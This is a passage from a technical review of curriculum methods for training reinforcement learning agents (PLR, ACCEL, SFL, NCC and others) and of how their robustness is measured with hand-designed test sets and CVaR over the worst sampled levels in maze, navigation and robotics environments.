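| DEGen with MNA | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

DR and PLR with PVL have almost the same average score overall, but PLR leads by 19 points on the labyrinths and DR leads by 13 on the rest. PLR would probably have had the higher average if the set had included one more labyrinth, and there is no particular reason why labyrinths should make up three-eighths of a test. The labyrinths also account for most of DEGen's lead over DR, which is 20 points on the full set and only 5 without them.

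Several of the mazes have become too easy to distinguish between the methods. Every method in the table succeeded on all attempts in SixteenRooms, and DEGen did so on all five mazes outside the labyrinths, which leaves no room for a better method to score higher.

Mead and colleagues give DR's average a standard error of 0.05, based on differences among the eight agents. This accounts for chance variation in training but not for the choice of mazes, and training more agents would not reduce the uncertainty from that choice. If the eight mazes were a random sample from a larger collection, the differences between their scores would imply a standard error of about 0.10.

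The ranking changed again when the researchers added a key and a locked door. They made eight new test mazes in which the agent must fetch the key to reach the goal, and left out the labyrinths because the key would have been on the agent's path anyway. PLR with MaxMC dropped to 0.29, while DR scored 0.52 and DEGen 0.93. After training on larger mazes of 17 by 17 cells, DEGen averaged 0.78 and PLR with MNA 0.77, but on one of the eight test mazes DEGen succeeded 23% of the time and PLR 69%. With 21 by 21 cells, DEGen averaged 0.80 and PLR 0.43, though DEGen's training takes about four times as long as PLR's.

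A third test used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto storage squares. Mead and colleagues took the first 20 levels no bigger than 13 by 13 from a published collection. ACCEL with MaxMC did best, with an average success rate of about one half. That average includes seven levels on which it succeeded at least 80% of the time and four that it did not solve in any of its eight runs. The designers presumably made sure that every level can be solved, so the four unsolved levels are probably real failures, at least for an agent that sees only 25 cells at a time.

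The main DEGen results include no CVaR or other tail measure. The tables of individual levels come closest, since they show which of the chosen levels an agent fails.

### Zeros inside a high average

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger hand-designed set of 150 problems, which makes the difference between an average and a worst case easier to see. Each problem combines a level with a task. The level is a grid of rooms with doors, keys, balls and coloured squares. A task might be to go to a ball and then to a red square, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it completes the whole task. Both the task and the level can vary during training.

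They compared DR, robust PLR, ACCEL and ACCEL-0, a version of ACCEL that starts from one-room, one-step problems and edits them to make them harder. Five agents per method attempted each problem ten times, for 50 attempts per problem. The main score was the *interquartile mean*, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This reduces the influence of outliers, but the lowest quarter could all be zeros without changing the score. On this measure, robust PLR and both versions of ACCEL scored about 90%.

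The results for individual problems are much less even. The first two rows of this table are averages over groups of 20 problems, and the others are single problems under the names Furelos-Blanco and colleagues gave them:

| Problem or group | DR | Robust PLR | ACCEL | ACCEL-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 one-room problems | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 20 six-room problems | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
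| Key temple: ball offer (six rooms) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Corridors: find (six rooms) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Key temple: ritual (six rooms) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Four balls: arrange balls (four rooms) | 0 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Four balls: place keys (four rooms) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Robust PLR failed the "ball offer" problem in all 50 attempts, which its headline score of 90% does not show. Its true success rate on that problem may be slightly above zero, since a rate of 5% would produce 50 straight failures about 8% of the time. The averages also hide differences between methods. Robust PLR and ACCEL have equal averages on the six-room group, but on the two four-room problems, each does well where the other struggles.

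*Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) contains another example, from a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. ACCEL does better in some test environments and SHED, a newer curriculum method, does better in others, but the main text reports only the aggregate.

DR's near-total failure in the table was mostly a result of the random generator that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues gave it. In that first experiment, they drew tasks and levels independently, and only 2.7% of the training problems were solvable. In most of the others, the task mentioned an object that the level lacked. When they drew tasks that mentioned only objects in the level, 83.4% were solvable, and DR matched the adaptive methods at about 92%. With more complicated tasks, which could branch, DR did slightly better than robust PLR.

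They also calculated CVaR on 10,000 randomly sampled problems. They made sure that each problem was solvable by searching through the steps of the task and the orders in which the agent could unlock doors. ACCEL and ACCEL-0 did better than robust PLR on the hardest of these problems, although all three had scored similarly on the hand-designed set. Rutherford and colleagues found a similar contrast between the two types of test for SFL.

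### Reaching 99% sooner

Driving research can use recorded traffic instead of hand-designed levels. In August 2026, Koprulu and colleagues added curriculum learning to GPUDrive, a simulator that runs hundreds of recorded scenarios at once, with a single policy controlling many vehicles. Their curricula are variants of PLR that score scenarios by estimated regret, by learnability, or by how far the policy's driving departs from the human drivers'.

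The main result is that a curriculum reached 99% success a billion steps earlier than DR and cut training time by 77%. Updating the curriculum took only about 1% of the training time. The curricula also beat simpler ones based on fixed attributes of the scenarios, with one exception at the largest scale.

This is a large practical saving, but the success rate gives little information about the remaining 1%. Success here is the share of controlled vehicles that reach their goals, so two training methods could both reach 99% with quite different failures. Suppose there are 100 scenarios with 20 vehicles in each. The success rate is 99% if one vehicle fails in each of 20 scenarios, and also if all 20 vehicles fail in one scenario and none fail elsewhere. In the second case, the policy cannot handle one scenario at all, which an engineer would want to know.

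### The same curriculum with a steadier learner

A test score also depends on how well the agent's network learns from the levels it gets. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, from November 2026, examines this in Kinetix, a large space of physics tasks built from shapes, joints and thrusters. Kinetix comes in small, medium and large configurations and has its own set of human-designed test tasks.

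As the tasks became more complex, the network trained with PLR developed larger weights and less varied internal representations, and its value function got worse at predicting which situations would turn out better. In the large configuration, PLR kept replaying levels with high PVL even though the agent rarely solved them and their learnability was low.

The researchers then changed the learner but kept the curriculum rules and the two billion training steps per agent. They capped the size of the network's weights and had the value function predict a distribution over possible returns instead of a single number. The success rate, averaged over PLR, SFL and ACCEL, rose in all three configurations, and performance on unfamiliar tasks also improved. In the large configuration, capping the weights accounted for most of the gain. The experiments show that success can rise substantially without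 a change to the curriculum rule, though they do not prove that growing weights caused the original problem.

This complicates comparisons between papers. If ACCEL scores 0.9 in one paper and PLR scores 0.8 in another, the difference may come from the learner rather than the curriculum. Comparisons within a paper are safer because the methods usually share a learner, but the ranking could still change if that learner fails more under one curriculum than another. Researchers can't completely separate the effects of the learner and the curriculum, because changing the learner also changes which levels an adaptive curriculum picks.

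### The case for and against hand-designed levels

The best argument for hand-designed levels is that people can choose situations they care about. Someone who wants a car to drive round a real Formula One circuit has little interest in the car's average return on random loops. People can also build a level to test one particular ability. In a problem that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues call "myopic", the agent must go to a square. One square is behind a locked blue door, but unlocking that door makes the rest of the task impossible, so the agent has to find another square. The agents often got this wrong. In a separate experiment, a network given information about only the next step of the task did almost as well as the full version. Together these results suggest that the agents had not learned to plan ahead, which an average over random levels would not have shown.

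Results on the same fixed set are also less comparable across papers than they seem, because test mazes with the same name are only certain to have their walls in the same place. The agents in the 2021 maze experiments see a block of 7 by 7 cells and those of Mead and colleagues see 5 by 5, so the same labyrinth is a different problem for each. Training mazes vary in size and number of walls, the learners differ, and the ACCEL tests counted episodes in a way that favoured short ones.

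Scores on a reused test set can also become misleading. If researchers adjust their methods until they do well on the same eight mazes, or publish mainly the methods that do, the scores will gradually overstate how well those methods work elsewhere. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tuned their methods on 300 separate, randomly sampled problems to avoid fitting them to the test set, but this does not stop a whole field from settling on methods that suit a popular test set.

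The choice of levels can also favour agents with a particular habit. Robust PLR's maze agent learned, roughly, to follow the wall on its right. This always leads to the goal eventually in a maze without loops, such as those PerfectMaze generates, but it can send the agent round the same block forever in a maze with detached walls. A test set with many loop-free mazes would make this agent look more capable than it is.

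The most serious objection to using a fixed test set to study worst cases is that the set has no known relation to the level space. Robust PLR's score of zero on one of 150 problems proves that it has a weakness, but we can't infer from it whether such problems are one in ten or one in a billion. We could estimate this by sampling levels at random, because the share of failures in a random sample estimates the share in the distribution.

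However, random sampling can also miss rare structures. If a structure occurs in one random level out of a million, a sample of 10,000 levels has only about a 1% chance of including it. Mazes that require a key are a less extreme example. Mead and colleagues say these mazes make up a very small part of the random levels in their environment. If people expect an agent to encounter such a structure in use, they have to add it to the test deliberately.

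## How the worst share of sampled levels is measured

Rutherford and colleagues proposed scoring each agent only on the levels where it does worst in a large random sample, to focus on its failures. Their score is a conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. Rigter (2022) writes in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that central banks recommend CVaR for assessing financial risk.

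### A mean over the worst levels

CVaR at level α is the mean success rate over the α% of levels on which the agent does worst. To calculate CVaR at 10% on 1,000 levels, we sort the levels by the agent's success rate, take the lowest 100 and average them. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give the general definition:

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

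Here X is the success rate on a randomly drawn level, E is the average, and VaR_α(X), the *value at risk*, is the α-quantile of X. If the 10% quantile is 0.6, a tenth of the levels have success rates of 0.6 or less, and CVaR is the average success rate over that tenth. Finance papers often apply the measure to losses and average over the highest values instead of the lowest.

For a sample of N levels with success rates sorted from lowest to highest, p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_N, the calculation is

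CVaR_α = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k) / k, where k = αN

Policy A from the earlier example always succeeds on nine easy levels and succeeds half the time on a hard one, while policy B succeeds 80% of the time on all ten. Their scores are:

| Levels included | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% (one level) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Worst 50% (five levels) | (0.5 + 4) / 5 = 0.9 | 0.8 |
| All 100% (ten levels) | (0.5 + 9) / 10 = 0.95 | 0.8 |

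Policy B has the higher CVaR at α = 10%, and policy A has the higher CVaR at α = 50%. In a larger set of levels with the same proportions, A's CVaR is 1 − 0.05/α for any α of at least 10%, so the two policies tie at α = 25%. Reporting CVaR at a single α could therefore favour either policy, depending on the value chosen. Rutherford and colleagues report CVaR at a range of α values.

The two formulas can give different results when many levels have the same success rate. A's median success rate is 1, and all ten of its levels are at or below 1, so the first formula gives 0.95 at α = 50% instead of 0.9. Ties like this are common because ten episodes on a level can produce only eleven different success rates. Taking exactly k levels avoids the problem.

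To see how CVaR differs from other summaries, suppose agents C, D and E each attempt 100 levels. All three always succeed on 90 of them and differ only on the other ten.

| | Agent C | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates on the ten worst levels | ten at 0.6 | one at 0, nine at 0.6 | nine at 0, one at 0.6 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% quantile | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| CVaR at 10% | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
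| Mean | 0.96 | 0.954 | 0.906 |

The 10% quantile is the same for all three because it depends only on the tenth-worst level. Rigter criticizes quantiles in general for ignoring how bad the outcomes beyond them are. The minimum doesn't distinguish D, which always fails on one level, from E, which always fails on nine. It also depends on sample size, because testing more levels can lower it but never raise it. An imperfect agent will probably fail every attempt on at least one of 10,000 levels, so many agents would tie at 0. The mean separates D from E by only about 5 points, while CVaR separates them by 48.

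CVaR at 100% is the mean, and as α shrinks, CVaR approaches the minimum.

### Worst episodes and worst training runs

Other reinforcement learning papers use the name CVaR for averages over the worst episodes or the worst training runs. Chan and colleagues propose the first to measure how unreliable a finished agent is from one episode to the next, and the second to measure how badly training can turn out. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies CVaR to the episodes of each finished agent. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, apply it to training runs. They generated 100,000 random datasets, trained a policy on each and measured each policy's performance. Their "1%-CVaR" is the average performance of the worst 1,000 policies.

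These scores can rank agents differently from CVaR over levels. Suppose A and B play the ten solvable levels equally often. A fails in 5% of all its episodes, so half of its worst 10% of episodes are failures and its CVaR over episodes is 0.5. B fails in 20% of its episodes, so its worst 10% are all failures and its CVaR over episodes is 0. A leads by 0.5 to 0 over episodes, while B leads by 0.8 to 0.5 over levels. When every episode scores either 0 or 1, CVaR over episodes depends only on the overall failure rate, not on whether failures are spread evenly across levels, as B's are, or concentrated on one.

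CVaR over training runs shows whether a method sometimes produces a bad agent, which matters to anyone who plans to train only one. However, it needs far more runs than most UED studies can carry out. For example, with ten training seeds, the worst 10% is a single agent.

### The procedure

Rutherford and colleagues calculate CVaR over levels as follows:

1. Collect 10,000 random levels, all of them solvable.
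2. Run one trained agent for ten episodes on each level.
3. Select the α% of levels on which that agent succeeded least often.
4. Run the agent again on the selected levels and average its success rate in the new episodes.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the agent from every training seed, then report the mean and standard error across seeds.

The new episodes in step 4 are there because some levels land among the worst partly through bad luck in the first ten.

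Rutherford and colleagues applied this to mazes, XLand-Minigrid and JaxNav, their own simulator, in which a wheeled robot steers towards a goal using distance readings from a laser scanner. They trained ten agents per method on mazes and single-robot JaxNav, and five on XLand-Minigrid and four-robot JaxNav. Ranking the levels takes 100,000 episodes per agent, or a million for a method with ten agents. The second run takes much less compute when α is small, since the worst 1% of 10,000 levels is 100 levels.

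The averaging over seeds comes last, so the result describes an average agent's performance on its worst levels. If nine agents have a CVaR of 0.8 and the tenth, which learned nothing, has a CVaR of 0, the reported mean is 0.72, with a standard error of 0.08. The mean alone would not distinguish this method from one whose ten agents all score 0.72.

Monette and colleagues reused the protocol in 2025, again with ten seeds per method. Gilewicz and colleagues adapted it for four-legged robots in 2026. They run each level in two separate passes of four episodes, rank the levels on one pass and score the worst ones on the other, then swap the passes and average the results. They report this *cross-fitted CVaR* only for the worst 25% of their random levels, which is 512 of 2,048.

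### Why solvability matters

UED theory is about regret, but this test measures success. If outcomes are scored only as success or failure and the best possible success rate on every level is 1, regret equals the failure rate, so the levels with the lowest success rates also have the highest regret.

Under these conditions, 1 − CVaR is the agent's average regret on its worst sampled levels. This average cannot exceed the agent's maximum regret over the whole level space, which is the quantity in the minimax theorem. A low CVaR is therefore evidence that the maximum regret is high, but a high CVaR doesn't show that it is low, since there may be worse levels outside the sample.

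The solvability filter keeps impossible levels from dominating the tail. If 5% of the sampled mazes were unsolvable, every agent would have a CVaR of 0 at α = 5% and below, so the test would not distinguish between methods.

In levels with four robots, Rutherford and colleagues check for a route to the goal separately for each robot, which does not guarantee that all four can succeed together. The robots are half a metre wide and the map's cells are one metre wide, so two robots side by side fill a corridor one cell wide. Each may have a clear route when alone but need to pass the other in such a corridor to reach its goal.

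A similar gap exists with a single agent, because a path search uses the whole map while the maze agent sees only 25 cells at a time. Even the best possible agent might therefore have some regret in the tail and a CVaR below 1. The comparison between methods is still fair, because all the agents have the same limited view.

On rough terrain, where a path search can't determine whether a level is solvable, Gilewicz and colleagues count a level as solvable for a particular robot if any trained agent succeeds on it at least once. With fourteen methods and five seeds, each level gets 280 attempts per pass. They identify the solvable levels on one pass and score the agents on the other, so that a single lucky episode does not count both as proof of solvability and as a success. The solvable set depends on which agents took part, since a better agent could add levels to it. The filter also removes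 any level that defeated all 70 agents, including some that may be possible but that every method fails. They use the filter only for a separate average, and their CVaR covers all the sampled levels, including any impossible ones.

A low success rate is a less reliable sign of high regret when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a slippery floor limits the best possible success rate on one level to 0.6. An agent that achieves 0.6 has no regret there, yet the level would rank among its worst by success rate. Rutherford and colleagues limit their study to deterministic environments that end in success or failure.

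Monette and colleagues also ran the evaluation on Craftax, a survival game in which an agent can succeed to varying degrees. A low return there may mean that the agent played badly or that the level offered little to collect, and ranking levels by return alone does not distinguish between the two.

### Comparing methods on the same levels

Each agent's CVaR is computed on its own worst levels, so two agents may be scored on entirely different levels. This is reasonable because scoring both on one agent's worst levels can make equally fragile agents look different. Suppose two agents each fail on 100 levels, with no overlap, and solve all the others. On the first agent's worst levels, the first would score 0 and the second 1, and on the second agent's worst levels the scores would be reversed. Both score 0 when each is scored on its own worst levels.

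Rutherford and colleagues use what they call a *domination comparison* to check whether the two agents fail on the same levels, which CVaR does not show. For every sampled level, they average each method's success rate over all its seeds, then plot a heatmap of how many levels have each pair of rates. The cell at 90% on the horizontal axis and 40% on the vertical axis holds the number of levels that method X solves 90% of the time and method Y solves 40%. X solves the levels below the diagonal more often than Y does.

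With policy A on the horizontal axis and policy B on the vertical axis, the heatmap would have nine levels in the cell at (100%, 80%) and one in the cell at (50%, 80%). A does better on nine of the ten levels, but B has the higher CVaR at 10%.

Averaging over seeds can also hide failures that CVaR detects. Suppose a method produces ten agents, each of which always fails on its own separate 1% of the levels and solves the rest. Each agent's CVaR at 1% is 0. But nine of the ten agents solve each affected level, so the heatmap shows those levels at 90% and the method looks fairly reliable. Any one of these agents, if deployed, would still always fail on 1% of levels.

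Small differences in the heatmap may also be due to chance. Gilewicz and colleagues pool 40 episodes per method on each level, eight from each of five seeds. Even if two methods both had a true success rate of 0.5 on every level, their measured rates would differ by about 9 percentage points on average. They therefore calculate the average difference expected if the two methods had the same true success rate on each level, and compare the observed average with it. If the two are about equal, there is no evidence that the methods differ on individual levels.

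### Ranking a sample and searching for failures

Rutherford and colleagues call this procedure an "adversarial evaluation" in their paper and on their project page. The name partly fits, because the test picks out the levels on which the agent did worst. But all 10,000 levels are generated at random, independently of the agent, and the test never uses a failure to propose a new level.

An adversarial search would look for levels where the agent does worse by changing a level in small steps. It might start from a maze that the agent solves 60% of the time, move one wall, and keep the change if the success rate drops to 40%. After many such changes, it could reach a maze that a random sample of any practical size would almost certainly miss. But it could also fail to find a hard maze that a random sample happens to include, if no series of small changes that each lower the success rate leads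 to it.

Ranking the sampled levels makes it possible to estimate what share of levels an agent does badly on. If its success rate is below 0.2 on 100 of the 10,000 sampled levels, such levels make up about 1% of the solvable levels that the generator produces. The estimate is rough because ten episodes give only an approximate success rate on each level. Finding 100 such levels by searching for them would not show how common they are.

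### What the sampled levels leave out

Those proportions hold only for the generator that produced the levels. Rutherford and colleagues test agents on mazes with up to 60 walls and on JaxNav maps that measure 11 by 11 metres, with obstacles filling at most 60% of the cells. In XLand-Minigrid, the tasks come from a fixed collection of 3 million, and the grid is always 13 by 13 with four rooms. The worst 1% of such a sample therefore includes no larger mazes or five-room grids, even if the agent would do badly on them.

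How the methods compare can depend on how the test levels are generated. Rutherford and colleagues repeated the test on 10,000 easier levels for each of two environments, with at most 30 walls in the mazes and at most 30% of the cells filled in JaxNav. The methods then did about equally well in the mazes, even on their worst levels, but still differed clearly in JaxNav. The researchers' explanation is that a maze is hard mainly because of its walls, whereas a JaxNav robot also has to control its speed and turning, which can be difficult even around a few obstacles.

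The solvability filter also skews the sample toward open mazes relative to what the generator produces, because mazes with many walls are more likely to be unsolvable and so discarded.

In some environments, the filter would discard nearly every level. Rutherford and colleagues warn that random generation may rarely produce valid levels when the space of possible levels is vast. In the first experiment by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, 2.7% of problems were solvable. At that rate, collecting 10,000 solvable levels would take about 370,000 draws, each requiring a solvability check.

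Random draws miss some ordinary situations. The robot terrain of Gilewicz and colleagues can combine slopes, stairs, bumps, gaps and blocks. A plain staircase is one possible level, but a random draw produces one only if it sets the other four features close to zero. If "close" means within a tenth of each feature's range, this happens about once in 10,000 draws, so a sample of 2,048 levels would probably contain no plain staircase. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore test staircases separately, along with slopes, trenches, waves and blocks. They build 64 versions of each terrain at each of four strengths and report these results separately from those for random levels.

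## Which methods lead on the worst levels in mazes and navigation

Rutherford and colleagues introduced the CVaR test in the same paper as SFL, and SFL beat every other practical method on the worst levels in all four of their environments. Monette and colleagues ran the test again in 2025 with NCC, which trains on a buffer of levels with adjustable probabilities. NCC beat SFL in both of the environments that the two studies share, but it needed exact regret as its score in mazes and learnability in XLand-Minigrid.

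### SFL's results in four environments

Two of the four environments are versions of JaxNav, one with a single robot and one with four. Each robot senses obstacles up to six metres away and sets its forward speed and turning speed ten times a second. It earns 4 points for reaching the goal and loses 4 for a collision. Smaller rewards and penalties encourage it to move towards the goal, keep clear of obstacles and waste no time. The other two environments are Minigrid, the familiar maze, and XLand-Minigrid.

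Rutherford and colleagues compared SFL with DR and with the ordinary and robust versions of PLR and ACCEL. In XLand-Minigrid they compared SFL only with DR and PLR, because the tasks there come from a fixed database and ACCEL can't edit them.

A fair comparison has to account for the computing time that SFL's extra episodes take. In single-robot JaxNav, SFL ran about 6% slower than ACCEL, so it was given 6% fewer training steps. Robust PLR took 84 minutes per run and robust ACCEL took 98, against 46 for SFL. In Minigrid, every method had the same number of learning updates, and SFL took about as long as DR and ordinary PLR. SFL's lead was broadest in the four-robot comparison, which also used equal updates. There, a run of SFL took about 25 hours on one graphics card and a run of ACCEL about 18, so SFL had 38% more computing time.

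| Environment | Agents per method | What was equal | Average performance | Worst levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JaxNav, one robot | 10 | Computing time (with ACCEL) | Similar over all random levels | SFL ahead |
| JaxNav, four robots | 5 | Learning updates | SFL ahead | SFL ahead |
| Minigrid | 10 | Learning updates | Most methods similar on hand-designed mazes | SFL ahead |
| XLand-Minigrid | 5 | Computing time (with PLR) | SFL ahead | SFL ahead |

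The Minigrid row is the clearest case of a difference that the older test missed. On the hand-designed mazes alone, the choice of curriculum seemed hardly to matter. In single-robot JaxNav, the methods performed similarly on average over all 10,000 random levels, but the gaps between them grew as α shrank. We should expect this when agents already solve nearly every level. If a method raises the success rate on the worst 1% of levels from 0.2 to 0.6 and changes nothing else, the overall mean rises by only 0.004.

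But SFL's lead also showed in some average scores. With four robots, SFL came first on a hand-designed set, which included maps for up to ten robots, and on 100 random maps. The existing curriculum methods did no better than DR there. In XLand-Minigrid, SFL had both the highest average return and the highest CVaR.

Rutherford and colleagues describe the ranking of the methods in words and show the CVaR scores only as curves, so the ranking is more certain than the size of any gap. Their level-by-level heatmaps are consistent with this ranking. In single-robot JaxNav, every method solved many of the levels, and where SFL and a baseline differed, SFL usually had the higher success rate.

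SFL's lead in Minigrid disappeared on easier mazes with at most 30 walls, where the robust methods did slightly better than SFL on the very worst levels. A user whose agent will mostly encounter open mazes like these therefore has little reason to prefer SFL to DR. In single-robot JaxNav, however, SFL kept a clear lead on the easier levels too.

### Why the regret estimates chose easy levels

A good estimate of regret should fall as the success rate rises. Rutherford and colleagues checked whether PVL and MaxMC do this in single-robot JaxNav. They took the best agent that PLR had trained with MaxMC and collected 2,500 levels, 250 from each tenth of the range of success rates. Then they ran the agent on those levels again and compared the PVL and MaxMC scores with the success rates.

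MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, which is the wrong direction, and did not correlate with learnability. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but varied so much that mastered levels could score as highly as half-learned ones. The researchers suspect the value function is the cause, because a robot that senses only its surroundings has trouble predicting how well it will do.

A simplified maze example illustrates the problem. Suppose that every success earns 0.9, which is also the best achievable return, and that the value function predicts 0.5 at every step of every maze. With no discounting (γ = λ = 1), the scores are as follows:

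| Maze | Success rate | True regret | MaxMC | Average PVL | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Half learned | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Never solved | 0 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Here the average PVL is 0.4 times the success rate, so PVL ranks the three mazes in the reverse order of their regret. MaxMC also ranks the unsolved maze last and gives the mastered maze the same score as the half-learned one. A better value function would predict 0.9 in the mastered maze, which would reduce that maze's PVL and MaxMC scores to zero.

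The correlation study covers one agent, from one method, in one environment, and the correlation for MaxMC was only slight. The levels that the methods stored during training are stronger evidence. Rutherford and colleagues measured the agent's success rate on these levels at intervals, and averaged the results over training and over three seeds:

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
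|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer (PVL) | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| PLR buffer (MaxMC) | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ACCEL buffer (PVL) | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| ACCEL buffer (MaxMC) | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| All random levels that SFL scored | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Levels that SFL selected | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The levels SFL selected came close to the maximum learnability of 0.25. Those in the PLR and ACCEL buffers were easier than a random sample but hardly more learnable. The random levels had a mean success rate of 0.69 and almost no learnability, which means the agent nearly always solved about seven in ten and nearly always failed the rest, many of which were probably impossible. PLR and ACCEL had filtered out many of the levels the agent failed but replaced them with levels it had already mastered.

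In JaxNav, the smaller size of SFL's set does not seem to fully explain its higher average learnability, because even the 50 levels with the highest PVL or MaxMC scores had low learnability. Size could matter because a short list of the best levels will naturally have a higher average than a long one. SFL trained only on the 100 most learnable of 5,000 random levels, while PLR's buffer held 1,000.

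### Changing the score and keeping the procedure

SFL and PLR differ in both how they collect levels and how they score them. To separate the effects of the two, Rutherford and colleagues swapped the scores in single-robot JaxNav and Minigrid. PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC, and SFL got worse when it used PVL. These results support their view that the score was the main weakness of the older methods. But SFL with learnability still did better than any other combination, so its collection procedure probably helps too.

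They also tried several other scores within SFL, all of them zero for levels that the agent always or never solves:

- A uniform score treats every level in between equally. It did worse than learnability but still beat all the older curriculum methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid.
- A score that is highest for rarely solved levels did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but poorly in XLand-Minigrid.
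- A score that is highest for nearly mastered levels did much worse in JaxNav but came closest to learnability in XLand-Minigrid.

The uniform score did well, which suggests that a good part of SFL's advantage comes from leaving out levels that the agent has already mastered or seems unable to solve. The exact shape of p(1 − p) matters less, although p(1 − p) was the only one of these scores that did well in both environments. In tests that moved the peak of the curve away from a success rate of 0.5, JaxNav agents did best with a peak at 0.6 and poorly with one at 0.99.

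Throughout training in XLand-Minigrid, SFL chose simpler tasks, with fewer rules than average, yet its agents performed better on their worst tasks than agents trained with other methods. Practice on tasks the agents could learn evidently carried over to harder ones, which is the assumption behind choosing tasks by learnability.

### True regret in JaxNav

The failure of PVL and MaxMC does not settle whether regret itself is a good basis for a curriculum. Rutherford and colleagues tested this in single-robot JaxNav with an *oracle*, a method that uses information unavailable to ordinary training algorithms. The oracle, Perfect Regret, follows the same steps as SFL but scores each level by its failure rate, 1 − p, and draws only solvable levels. It was the only method to match SFL on both the worst levels and the hand-designed set.

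Without the solvability filter, the same score performed poorly, because an impossible level has a failure rate of 1 and so ranks highest. The researchers conclude that the theory behind regret is sound and that the poor results come from its approximations. The result supports this for one environment, but they had no comparable oracle for four robots, where regret is hard to measure. A score that favours rarely solved levels also did poorly in XLand-Minigrid, which is a reason for caution about other environments.

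The tie is surprising in that Perfect Regret gives its highest score to solvable levels the agent has never solved, while SFL gives those levels zero. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises SFL for this, since a level can be difficult and still be feasible. It proposes training a classifier to predict which cases are feasible, which would supply some of the information the oracle already has.

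If neglecting those levels hurt performance in JaxNav, the oracle should have done better than SFL. Perhaps there were few such levels, or practice on half-learned levels was enough to solve them. JaxNav's rewards may also have kept the oracle from doing worse than SFL. Unlike a maze agent, which earns nothing until it reaches the goal, a JaxNav robot earns a small reward for getting closer, so it can learn from levels it never solves.

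### NCC with exact regret and with learnability

Monette and colleagues trained ten agents per method in Minigrid and XLand-Minigrid and compared NCC with DR, PLR and SFL. In Minigrid they could calculate the best achievable return on every maze, so they could give NCC the exact regret. This version led clearly on the worst solvable mazes, ahead of SFL and of NCC with learnability. The difference was again smaller on the hand-designed mazes, where NCC also raised the average but the methods' learning curves overlapped heavily.

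This result is stronger than the one for Perfect Regret, which only tied with SFL. Monette and colleagues suggest that regret may produce more robust agents because it keeps the game between the agent and the level-chooser zero-sum. Another possible explanation is that exact regret directs practice to solvable mazes the agent has never solved, which make up most of the worst levels.

However, this version of NCC relies on privileged information, because computing exact regret requires knowing the best possible result on each level. SFL needs only the agent's own successes and failures. Exact regret was not enough by itself, since PLR did not improve when it used exact regret in place of MaxMC. NCC's way of adjusting the probabilities seems to have made better use of it.

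In the Minigrid comparison, NCC and SFL also differed in more than their curricula. NCC used a learning rate four times as high as SFL's (0.001 against 0.00025), made one pass over each batch of experience instead of four, and gave its agents a small bonus for varying their actions. An NCC run took about 62 minutes and an SFL run about 28, even though NCC had the newer graphics card. Some of NCC's lead might therefore come from the learner settings or the extra computation. Running SFL with NCC's learner settings and the same computing time would show how much.

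In XLand-Minigrid, NCC improved on earlier methods when it scored tasks by learnability, but not when it used PVL. The gain with learnability was the largest in the study, and the results on the worst tasks roughly matched those on average. Computing time cannot explain this lead over SFL, since an NCC run took about three and a half hours and an SFL run more than nine. The result shows that learnability is a better score than PVL in this environment, but not how it compares with exact regret, which was unavailable.

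Monette and colleagues left out JaxNav, saying that single-robot scores were already highly saturated and that the four-robot version brought additional optimisation problems. But a high average is not a good reason to skip a test of the worst levels, because that test is meant for agents that solve nearly everything. As a result, there is no published comparison of SFL and NCC on JaxNav, SFL's best environment.

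### Tuning, extra episodes and suitable tasks

Rutherford and colleagues tuned their new method, SFL, less than the baselines on JaxNav, whereas new methods often win because their inventors tune them more carefully. They used 60 tuning runs for SFL, 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL. With three seeds per setting, that is about 20, 30 and 90 settings. They varied SFL's settings one at a time but tried PLR's and ACCEL's in combination, which made them more likely to find baseline settings that work well together. They chose the learner's own settings for DR and then used them for every method.

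The searches for SFL and PLR covered different buffer sizes. SFL did better in JaxNav with a set of 100 levels than with 1,000 or 5,000, but the smallest buffer the researchers tried for PLR was 1,000, so a smaller one might have helped PLR too. However, they also ran SFL's procedure with PVL in place of learnability and a set of 100 levels, and learnability still did better, so buffer size is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

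The extra episodes are a more serious qualification. The published settings imply these numbers of environment steps for each round of selection and the training that follows it:

| | Steps to score levels | Steps to train the agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| JaxNav | 5,000 × 2,000 = 10 million | 50 × 256 × 512 ≈ 6.6 million | 1.5 |
| Minigrid | 25,000 × 2,000 = 50 million | 100 × 256 × 256 ≈ 6.6 million | 7.6 |

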